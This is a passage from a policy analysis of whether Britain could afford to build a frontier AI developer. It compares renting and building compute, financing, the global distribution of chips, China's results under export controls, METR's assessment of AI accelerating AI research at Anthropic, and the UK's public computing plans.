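| Chips, servers and buildings, spread over their working lives | $7.6 billion | covered by the rent |
| Electricity, maintenance and other running costs | $0.9 billion | covered by the rent |
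| Rent for one gigawatt | none | $13 billion |
| Staff, data, security and everything else | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$11.5 billion (£8.4 billion)** | **$16 billion (£11.7 billion)** |

The cheaper option requires $38 billion (£28 billion) before the data centre can open at full size. Renting avoids that upfront expense and lets the company start sooner, but its costs then depend on market prices. The hourly price of GPU time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. In the same period, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. Prices can also fall, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared beside a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and sliding rental rates. A renter could also use machines in Norway or Texas,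 which would solve some practical problems but put the computing under another government's laws.

Renting a gigawatt of computing capacity would be enough to train one frontier model a year, assuming a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that used half of the capacity for research and training would spend $6.5 billion a year on this work, which is within the $3.1–7.3 billion implied for such a run and the experiments behind it. The other half would be available to serve customers. But the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year until at least early 2025, after which there is little public data on closed models. Another year of such growth would raise the price of the final run alone to around $3 billion, before any savings from better chips.

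The government's budget for 2025–26 included about £20 billion for research and development and £62 billion for the Ministry of Defence. If the British developer rented its compute, it would need nearly 60% of the research budget, or 19% of the defence budget. Building the data centre would cost more than the entire research budget. OpenAI plans to spend about £37 billion on compute in 2026, 1.8 times the UK's public research budget.

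So the state could pay for a first year if ministers made it a high enough priority. Britain has paid for costly strategic programmes before, including its nuclear deterrent. But the bill grows quickly. If the developer's rent tripled each year, as OpenAI's compute spending has done, it would reach $39 billion in the second year and $117 billion in the third, when the whole project would cost more than Britain spends on defence.

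No company can keep growing like that for long. Epoch AI calculates that AI investment across the industry will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and that the leading developers will soon be unable to grow much faster than the supply of chips. If the British company's rent instead rose by 70% a year, the recent pace of the hyperscalers' capital spending, it would reach $38 billion (about £27 billion) in the third year. That is still well above the entire public research budget, and the company would have started with a fraction of its rivals' capacity.

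### Could customers and investors pay?

Comparing these costs with public budgets may seem unfair, because customers and investors pay for OpenAI and Anthropic, not governments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic made $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute. The company has also spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a British company could do the same, it would not be limited by what the Treasury can spend.

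OpenAI depends much more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), but The Information reports that it was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Investors have been willing to cover losses of this size for a company with a billion users.

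Lenders will also provide a great deal of money before the revenue arrives. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion that has since been lent for it. This is the best evidence against the second premise, because it shows that a developer can get a gigawatt of chips without tens of billions of dollars in the bank, so long as lenders believe it will be able to pay the rent.

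A newcomer would struggle to get loans like these. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, promised to cover losses up to a limit on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for them if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Both companies profit when more of Google's chips are used, and Anthropic had billions of dollars in sales. A British start-up would have little track record to show lenders or suppliers. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, which is unusually large for a new London company but would cover the rented budget for less than four weeks.

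If the money were private, much of it would probably come from America, the Gulf or Asia, because few British funds could invest on this scale. The investors would want shares and a say in the company, so the developer could end up based in London but mostly foreign-owned, as DeepMind did.

The government could instead guarantee a British developer's debt, as Broadcom did for Anthropic. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on the debt it did not. Some of that gap reflects the order in which lenders get their money back, so 2.75 percentage points is the most that the guarantee could have been worth. A saving of that size on $38 billion of debt would be about $1 billion a year. The guarantee would cost the Treasury little at first, but it would not bring in any customers. If the company failed to find them, taxpayers could owe most of the $38 billion, and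 their security would be a building full of chips that lose value every year.

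## Why frontier AI is concentrated in the US and China

A British developer that raised the money for its first gigawatt would still start behind. The third premise of the case against a bid is that it would stay behind, because the leaders' advantage sustains itself. This premise holds only if being ahead in AI makes it easier to stay ahead. The leaders' current position does not prove that it does, since Nokia once sold more mobile phones than any other company and later lost its lead.

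### Who holds the world's compute

Researchers measure the distribution of compute in several ways. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) records the locations of about 500 large systems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production figures to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who bought them.

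| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI supercomputers | March 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Country where the chips ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Ownership of the chips | end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers alone) | just over 5% |

The estimates agree on the US but differ threefold on China. Pilz and colleagues' data are the oldest and cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The ownership estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the 660,000 raises China's share to 8–9%, close to the customs-based estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its data centres.

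Rented chips are also hard to assign to one country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean firm, the chips count towards Malaysia by location, Singapore by ownership and China only by use. Even so, Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and more than any of these estimates for the whole of China.

Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies' share of AI supercomputing doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Pilz and colleagues note that the UK, Germany and Japan, once important in supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

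### Money, chips, users and know-how

Revenue is the best-documented way a lead sustains itself. A better model attracts customers, and their payments buy compute for the next model. According to You and Bye, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Their combined sales had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, while few technology companies with sales above $1 billion have ever doubled them in a year.

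You and Bye warn that the latest surge may be temporary. It began when coding agents became good enough for wide use in late 2025, and growth may already have slowed during 2026. But slower growth would not move the money to anyone else. Mistral was still earning less than $1 billion a year when they compared the companies.

Finance adds to this advantage. Five large American cloud and internet companies raised $163 billion of debt, net of repayments, in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. The figures are from the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Lenders trust these companies because their older businesses, such as advertising and software, could repay much of the debt even if AI earned less than expected. Anthropic benefited from that trust through guarantees from Google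 and Broadcom.

Long contracts for future AI chips, like Anthropic's, matter more than having bought chips early. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past year, so a company that bought none before then has missed less than half of it.

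Power is harder to catch up on, and Pilz and colleagues expect it to be the main constraint on growth. If the trends they measured continue, the leading system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. A newcomer may wait years for the land and grid connection that an established company already has.

The evidence that user feedback helps explain this concentration is weaker. Developers can use conversations with users to find where a model fails and to train it further. But in October 2026, Anthropic had a higher-scoring model than OpenAI despite having far fewer users. Feedback from paying programmers may be more useful than feedback from a much larger number of casual chats.

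Know-how spreads when researchers change jobs or publish, and investors will pay heavily for a few well-known people. Records of failed experiments spread less easily. Anthropic evidently considers such information valuable. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's research, Anthropic removed material from the published findings that it thought "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

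### AI that speeds up AI research

If developers' models do part of their research, a developer with better models than its rivals can also make new ones faster. To find out whether this was happening at Anthropic, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and model scores, including those of unreleased models.

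METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for tasks where it is clear what counts as success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. After October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', or that its earlier scores might have been too low.

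METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. However, METR's team had not set out to find this result and had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

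Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace and training compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling progress in methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the required increase in labour is four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

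Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. His argument uses this formula:

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company needs about 3.5 times the labour to double progress with the same research compute, but only twice the labour if it also doubles its compute. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration.

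The leaders have an advantage under both explanations. If METR is right, they benefit from having the best models first, and if Tadepalli is right, they also benefit from being able to afford more experiments. However, a British laboratory can also speed up its research by buying access to Claude. It would lack only the unreleased models, which METR found could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

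One company's acceleration also does not prove that the gap between companies is growing, because its rivals may be accelerating too. But if the frontier moves twice as fast, a developer that stays four months behind trails by twice as much capability. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The mechanism could therefore be very important, though the evidence for it is still only about a year of data from one company.

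### China's results with less compute

China is the strongest counterexample to the claim that compute decides which countries lead in frontier AI. At its launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than the leading OpenAI and Google models. Four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made chips.

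Epoch AI's estimates imply that all of China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That is only slightly more than OpenAI alone used, and several Chinese developers and many other businesses had to share it. Chips rented abroad would add to the total, but probably not enough for any Chinese developer to match OpenAI.

So a developer can get close to the frontier with much less compute than the leaders have, partly because reproducing an advance takes less compute than making it first. But Chinese companies are still buying compute as fast as they can. Rhodium estimates that they will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. It puts American investment in data centres at about $800 billion.

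The Chinese companies earn far less than they invest. Seven leading Chinese developers had combined annual revenue of $10.7 billion, about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Some are growing very quickly. Z.ai's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August. But publishing a model's weights lets other companies sell the same model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August, and a day later twelve competitors were offering the model, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, which cites an Epoch AI report. Within 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's use on the marketplace OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

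Better models therefore do little to help these companies earn the revenue to buy more compute, so they need other funding. State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provide 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14%. The big internet companies use profits from their other businesses, and this spending has reduced their free cash flow, the cash left after investment. For Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, it fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

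A large home market also helps. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China's open models and its manufacturing strengthen each other, because cheap models spread quickly through factories, logistics networks and robotics.

### What export controls do to China

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. China produces far too few chips of its own to make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data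 centre in Tennessee.

The controls do not fully cut off China's access to chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats this mismatch as consistent with large-scale smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow.

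The US has since loosened the controls, and some of the remaining restrictions come from China. American officials approved licences to sell China more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to government records that EconoTimes (2026) describes, although the records do not confirm any deliveries. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so this stockpile equals nearly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to preserve demand for Chinese chips.

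Britain faces no such restrictions, so a British company could order the chips that Moonshot has trouble getting. The French company Mistral can already buy Nvidia's newest chips and study the same open-weight models, yet it trails the best Chinese companies, which suggests that capital, customers and the number of experienced engineers also matter a great deal. In the first eight months of 2026, leading Chinese start-ups, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion), and Moonshot's valuation rose to more than ten times its level at the end of 2025. China's record weakens the claim that nobody can stay close to the leaders, but it is less encouraging for a country without a comparable market, investors or state funding.

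### What could weaken the leaders' position

The five largest AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around 30% of the world's total. One gigawatt for a British developer would have been another 4–5%, so enough chips existed. But the remaining chips ran other AI services or belonged to cloud companies with customers of their own, and several of the largest owners either compete at the frontier or have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. A British developer would need those owners to rent it a large block of chips for several years, at a price that a company with few customers could pay.

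Financing could also tighten. If lenders lost confidence, chips would become cheaper, which would help a government willing to keep spending. However, newcomers usually lose their funding before established companies do, and Anthropic has plenty of cash. A slump would also slow the arrival of new chips, so the leaders' existing data centres would keep their value for longer. Britain would gain only if the slump stopped its rivals' research while its own developer still had money from the state or unusually patient investors.

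New methods could change the race more fundamentally. Digital Catapult's *The UK at the AI frontier* reports signs of diminishing returns from larger models, and argues that smaller, more specialised designs could let the UK compete. In April 2026, the Alan Turing Institute identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, training methods and types of hardware. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) says the institute expected progress to come from combining them. But the institute concluded that access to large-scale compute would continue to separate countries, and that automated research could greatly increase how many ideas developers pursue at once. A company with more chips and better AI researchers could try more of the 15 approaches.

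A challenger has won with a new method before. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a far smaller organisation, used it more successfully than Google did. But the transformer worked better with more compute, and OpenAI soon needed billions of dollars from Microsoft. To free Britain from this pattern, a new method would have to produce frontier models with a modest number of chips and gain little from more. Otherwise, richer companies would do better with it as soon as they learned how it worked. The British team would also have to stay independent long enough to benefit, unlike DeepMind, which Google bought when it was less than four years old.

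## What the UK has: chips, electricity, money and people

To run one gigawatt of computing, a British developer would need about 900,000 H100-equivalents and £8.4–11.7 billion a year. All the AI chips in the UK, whoever owns them, probably amount to about 330,000 H100-equivalents, and only a small fraction of those are in public machines. The public money ministers have promised up to 2030 would pay for a few months of running the gigawatt. The UK is much better supplied with researchers, and private investors have begun to back a few of them heavily.

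### Britain's share of the world's AI chips

The UK has 1.2% of the world's AI chip capacity, according to the best current estimate, EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026). The US has 72%, China 9.9%, the European Union 5.1%, Japan 1.6% and South Korea 0.4%. The tracker also gives the US 58,000 H100-equivalents per million people, or nearly 20 million for a population of roughly 340 million. Combined with the shares above, that implies about 27 million worldwide and about 330,000 in the UK. The American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, so the tracker probably relies on the same data. A few misrecorded shipments could noticeably change a share as small as Britain's.

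The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) gives a higher figure of about 3%, or 1.8 gigawatts, but that covers all computing in about 330 data centres, many of which run websites or company databases. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which led on AI until July 2026, estimated that AI made up only a third of British demand in 2024. Its main scenario put AI capacity at 0.5 gigawatts in 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 460,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer with older chips, which roughly matches the tracker's figure. DSIT also warned that the UK's share could fall from 3% to 1.5% by 2030 because other countries are building faster.

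Lists of known supercomputers, such as the one by Pilz and colleagues, give different answers again, because they are so incomplete that one large machine can shift a small country's share. Results also depend on whether researchers count by location or by ownership. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) found that Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. The UK has the opposite problem, because American companies own many of the chips there.

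### Isambard-AI and the public machines

The UK's most powerful supercomputer is Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. It contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each combining a general-purpose processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The government paid £225 million for it, TechInformed reports. The university went from funding to a working system in less than two years, while projects of this size usually take three to five. In November 2025, Isambard-AI was 11th on the TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers.

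A GH200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the earlier estimate of 351 million chip-hours for a frontier training run applies to it directly:

351 million chip-hours ÷ 5,448 chips ≈ 64,400 hours ≈ 7.3 years

This assumes 40% utilisation, no breakdowns and no other users. Training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve the time. Including the experiments that precede a final run would raise the total to between 30 and 75 years. The final run would take about six weeks even on all 330,000 H100-equivalents in the UK, assuming their owners gave them up and they could be connected.

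Isambard-AI is still a serious research machine. It could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about a month. But it is small compared with the industry's current chip output. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in a single quarter of 2026, equivalent to one Isambard-AI every six hours.

Isambard-AI is the main part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public computers that researchers, public bodies and companies can apply to use. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. Over £1 billion of this would expand the AIRR twentyfold, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". Up to £750 million would pay for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, for scientific modelling as well as AI.

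An exaFLOP is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. The AIRR's 21 exaFLOPS figure is based on 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, so it implies a speed per chip nearly four times the 16-bit speed in the training calculation. The 2030 target is about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If these chips formed one machine, they could finish the training run in about four and a half months, but DSIT plans a mixture of supercomputers and rented cloud capacity.

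A twentyfold increase in five years would expand the AIRR by an average of 82% a year, well below the recent worldwide growth of about 150% a year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If the worldwide pace lasted until 2030, which is doubtful, the AIRR's share of the world's capacity would fall to about a fifth of its present level, despite the AIRR being 20 times as large.

DSIT based the target on a forecast that the public sector would need up to 0.2 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, mainly to run models in health care, and not on the needs of frontier training. AISI and companies backed by the government's Sovereign AI programme also get a guaranteed share of the machines. But most of the planned growth in British compute depends on private data centres.

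### Electricity and the wait for a connection

Industrial electricity costs about four times as much in the UK as in the US, according to both DSIT and the Tony Blair Institute. This difference would add about a fifth to the total yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which is a sizeable handicap, but a well-funded company could bear it.

DSIT's comparison shows a smaller gap. It puts the cost of a data centre at £9.50 per watt in London, £8.40 in northern Virginia and £8.50 in Spain and Norway. DSIT multiplies the London figure by one gigawatt and concludes that training GPT-4 in the UK would have cost £9.5 billion. That estimate is far too high, since the same document says GPT-4 needed only 10–100 megawatts, and its final run cost about $40 million. The comparison between countries is more useful, and suggests a company building for Europe would save money by building in Spain or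 Norway.

Waiting for a grid connection is a bigger problem than the price of electricity. The Tony Blair Institute reports waits of a decade and a queue of projects totalling 771 gigawatts, more than seven times the UK's generating capacity. Many of these projects will never go ahead, and the government is reforming the queue so that those ready to build can move up. AI chips stay useful for perhaps three to seven years, so a data-centre company that waited ten years would miss at least one full generation of hardware.

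The government's answer is AI Growth Zones, areas where ministers help developers get land, planning permission and power for very large data centres. DSIT wanted several zones to supply at least 500 megawatts each by 2030, and at least one to supply more than a gigawatt. It also wanted companies to generate some electricity on site, from renewables or eventually small nuclear reactors, which would reduce their dependence on the grid. A one-gigawatt zone would be big enough for the British developer in the earlier budget, but the developer would have to wait until about 2030, and the zones are also meant to serve ordinary business demand.

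A designated zone still needs power lines and substations to be built. The Tony Blair Institute warned that ministers might use the zones to work around deeper problems, or attach the label to projects that would have happened anyway. It wanted an eight-month legal deadline for planning decisions and a dedicated authority to run the zones.

The zones are part of a plan for at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres in the UK by 2030. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, filling all 6 gigawatts with up-to-date AI chips would cost about £166 billion. DSIT counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres in the year before July 2025, but some of that was only promised.

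### What companies have built, delayed and dropped

Microsoft's withdrawal from a project at Loughton in Essex illustrates the power problem. Nscale, a British cloud company backed by Nvidia, planned a £2 billion data centre there with 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Radar Digital, *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse*, 2026). Microsoft agreed in 2025 to lease computing at the site (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). A GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the site would have had more than ten times the capacity of Isambard-AI.

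The date for grid power then slipped to the 2030s, and Microsoft pulled out in October 2026. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Nscale remains committed to the site. But Nscale has lost its anchor tenant (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*), the large customer whose rent makes it easier to borrow for construction. Nscale had also pledged to install 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the UK by the end of 2026 (NVIDIA, *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’*).

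When OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, OpenAI said it would explore using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the possibility of 31,000 later. This did not commit OpenAI to buying anything, so the chips should not count as British capacity until somebody installs them. Even 31,000 chips as fast as the GB300 would add less than 5% to the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

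Google, by contrast, has opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London. AI Magazine (2026) values it at £5 billion, but that was Google's figure for two years of investment across the UK, including research. At London Tech Week in June 2026, the cloud company Nebius committed about £1.7 billion to raise its British AI capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. The chip designer AMD promised up to £2 billion over five years, and BT and Nscale said they would put AI data centres on three BT sites that already have buildings and power. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, puts the week's public and private announcements at more than £4 billion in total, but this combines different kinds of spending over different periods.

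### Public money and the hardware plan

The government launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in British AI companies. The fund offers a start-up up to £10 million in exchange for shares, up to a million GPU-hours on public supercomputers, fast-track visas for new hires, and grants and contracts of up to £10 million. It also offers access to national datasets, something private investors cannot match.

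A million GPU-hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for just over a week. They are worth about £1.5 million at $2 an hour, and are enough to train a model with 24 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This is a lot of compute for a company with ten employees, but less than 0.3% of the frontier training run. Cosine, one of the companies in the programme, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign for users including BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems. Hazell calls it a frontier model, but if Cosine has only the fund's maximum allocation, it would need much more compute from elsewhere to train such a model from scratch.

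In June 2026 the government added a plan for AI hardware. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) describes the £1.1 billion as money for the chip industry, but most of it is for buying a computer. Hazell lists these items:

- £750 million for a new national AI supercomputer, due in 2030
- £120 million for a hardware innovation programme
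- £45 million for skills
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a hardware investment fund that Playground Global, an American firm, will lead

They add up to £1.065 billion, which is presumably where the headline figure comes from. The new supercomputer will join the AIRR, for which the Roadmap had already promised over £1 billion, so adding the two plans together would probably count some money twice.

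Of the £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips. That includes a £150 million "advance market commitment", a promise to buy inference chips that meet a set standard once they exist. A guaranteed customer can help a new chip company raise money, because investors otherwise must bet on demand as well as the technology. Hazell names Fractile and Olix as British firms that could benefit. Fractile designs chips that calculate inside the memory, which saves the time and energy of moving a model's weights between memory and processor.

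Even with both companies' chips, Britain would still depend on foreign suppliers, because the most advanced chip factories are in Asia, but a successful design could give it something that others need. That design might not stay in British hands. Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips to rival Nvidia's, raised about $700 million and then struggled to find customers. Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in.

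Much of the promised public money has yet to become working machines:

| Project | Source of money | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | public | £225 million | running |
| Zenith, Cambridge | public | £36 million | running |
| Sovereign AI Fund | public | £500 million | investing |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | public | up to £750 million | due in 2027 |
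| New AI supercomputer | public | £750 million | due in 2030 |
| Nebius expansion | private | about £1.7 billion | pledged, for completion by 2027 |
| AMD programme | private | up to £2 billion | pledged over five years |
| Loughton data centre | private | £2 billion | delayed, without Microsoft |

Zenith, a recent upgrade to Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer, has about six times Dawn's performance. Together, Isambard-AI and Zenith cost £261 million, enough to rent the British developer's gigawatt for about eight days. The Roadmap projected that annual spending on the AIRR would pass £300 million in 2029, around 3% of what that developer would need each year. Most of the later spending depends on Burnham's government keeping promises Starmer's government made.

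### Researchers and the companies they start

London's researchers can raise sums that are large compared with the public programmes. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion (about £800 million) in its first round, 1.6 times the entire Sovereign AI Fund. Silver led the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The fund also supports Ineffable, but its largest investment would add only about 1% to the $1.1 billion.

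The money would cover a $700 million final training run, the kind that would take Isambard-AI seven years, but not the experiments needed to prepare for it. Ineffable is instead betting on systems that learn mainly from their own trial and error. If that approach needs a great many chips, the company will have to look abroad for most of them.

One success would also be weak evidence about the rest of the industry. DSIT counted more than 5,800 AI companies in the UK in 2024, which together added £11.8 billion to the economy, slightly more than the annual cost of renting one gigawatt. That is a large base of firms and skilled workers, but most of the firms apply AI or sell related services.

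### Would more chips change Britain's rank?

Sherman's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* (2026) argues that partnerships with foreign suppliers are not enough, and that the UK needs its own compute to build competitive companies. Entrepreneur's *To maintain its edge, the UK isn’t doing enough for AI* argues that the new £750 million supercomputer is too modest. Kao Data's *The UK’s AI Ambition Gap* (2026) contrasts official talk of 10–12 gigawatts of demand within five to seven years with how little anyone is building. The company operates data centres and would gain from more support for them, but Microsoft's experience at Loughton supports Kao Data's complaint.

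The shortage has already affected research. Demand for an AI cluster run by the public funding body UKRI exceeded its capacity by 350% in one year, according to DSIT. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital built a model called RETFound to detect disease from eye scans. They had to shrink their images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, partly because they had limited computing power and partly because they had to store patient data securely. A few dozen more chips might have let them keep more of the detail, so modest public spending can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve Britain's position at the frontier.

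Improving that position would take far more. At American construction costs, doubling the number of AI chips in the UK would cost about £10 billion and bring its share to roughly 2.4%. If other countries bought nothing in the meantime, Britain would overtake Japan but still have less than half the European Union's total. Matching China's current total would cost about £70 billion. The chips might do little for British developers if customers kept buying from abroad. UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) notes that American technology companies hold an estimated £8 billion of UK government contracts, 16 times the size of the Sovereign AI Fund.

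Japan's government announced a $65 billion plan for AI and semiconductors in late 2024, more than 20 times the UK Roadmap's £2 billion. Japan still has fewer AI chips per person than the UK, according to the tracker, and the plan has not made it a frontier developer. The plan may yet succeed, because part of it is for chip manufacturing, which takes years to produce results. The Tony Blair Institute wants many more data centres in Britain to run AI in hospitals, schools and businesses. It advises against trying to train frontier models because Britain lacks the public money, land and energy to keep up.

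## Building a smaller national model or a shared one

The fourth premise of the case against a British bid is that there is no cheaper way to reach the frontier. The most promising candidate is fast following, in which a developer spends less by copying what has already worked at the frontier. Several countries could also share the cost of a single developer, which might make a frontier model affordable even though the total cost would be no lower.

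### Why following is cheaper than leading

A follower can skip some of a leader's failed experiments because the leader's product shows that at least one approach works. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as high. A small academic team likewise came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

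Followers still have to experiment. If they could skip most of this work, final training runs would take a larger share of their research budgets than of frontier companies' budgets. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Copying also takes time. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might still need three months for its own training run, while the rival kept improving.

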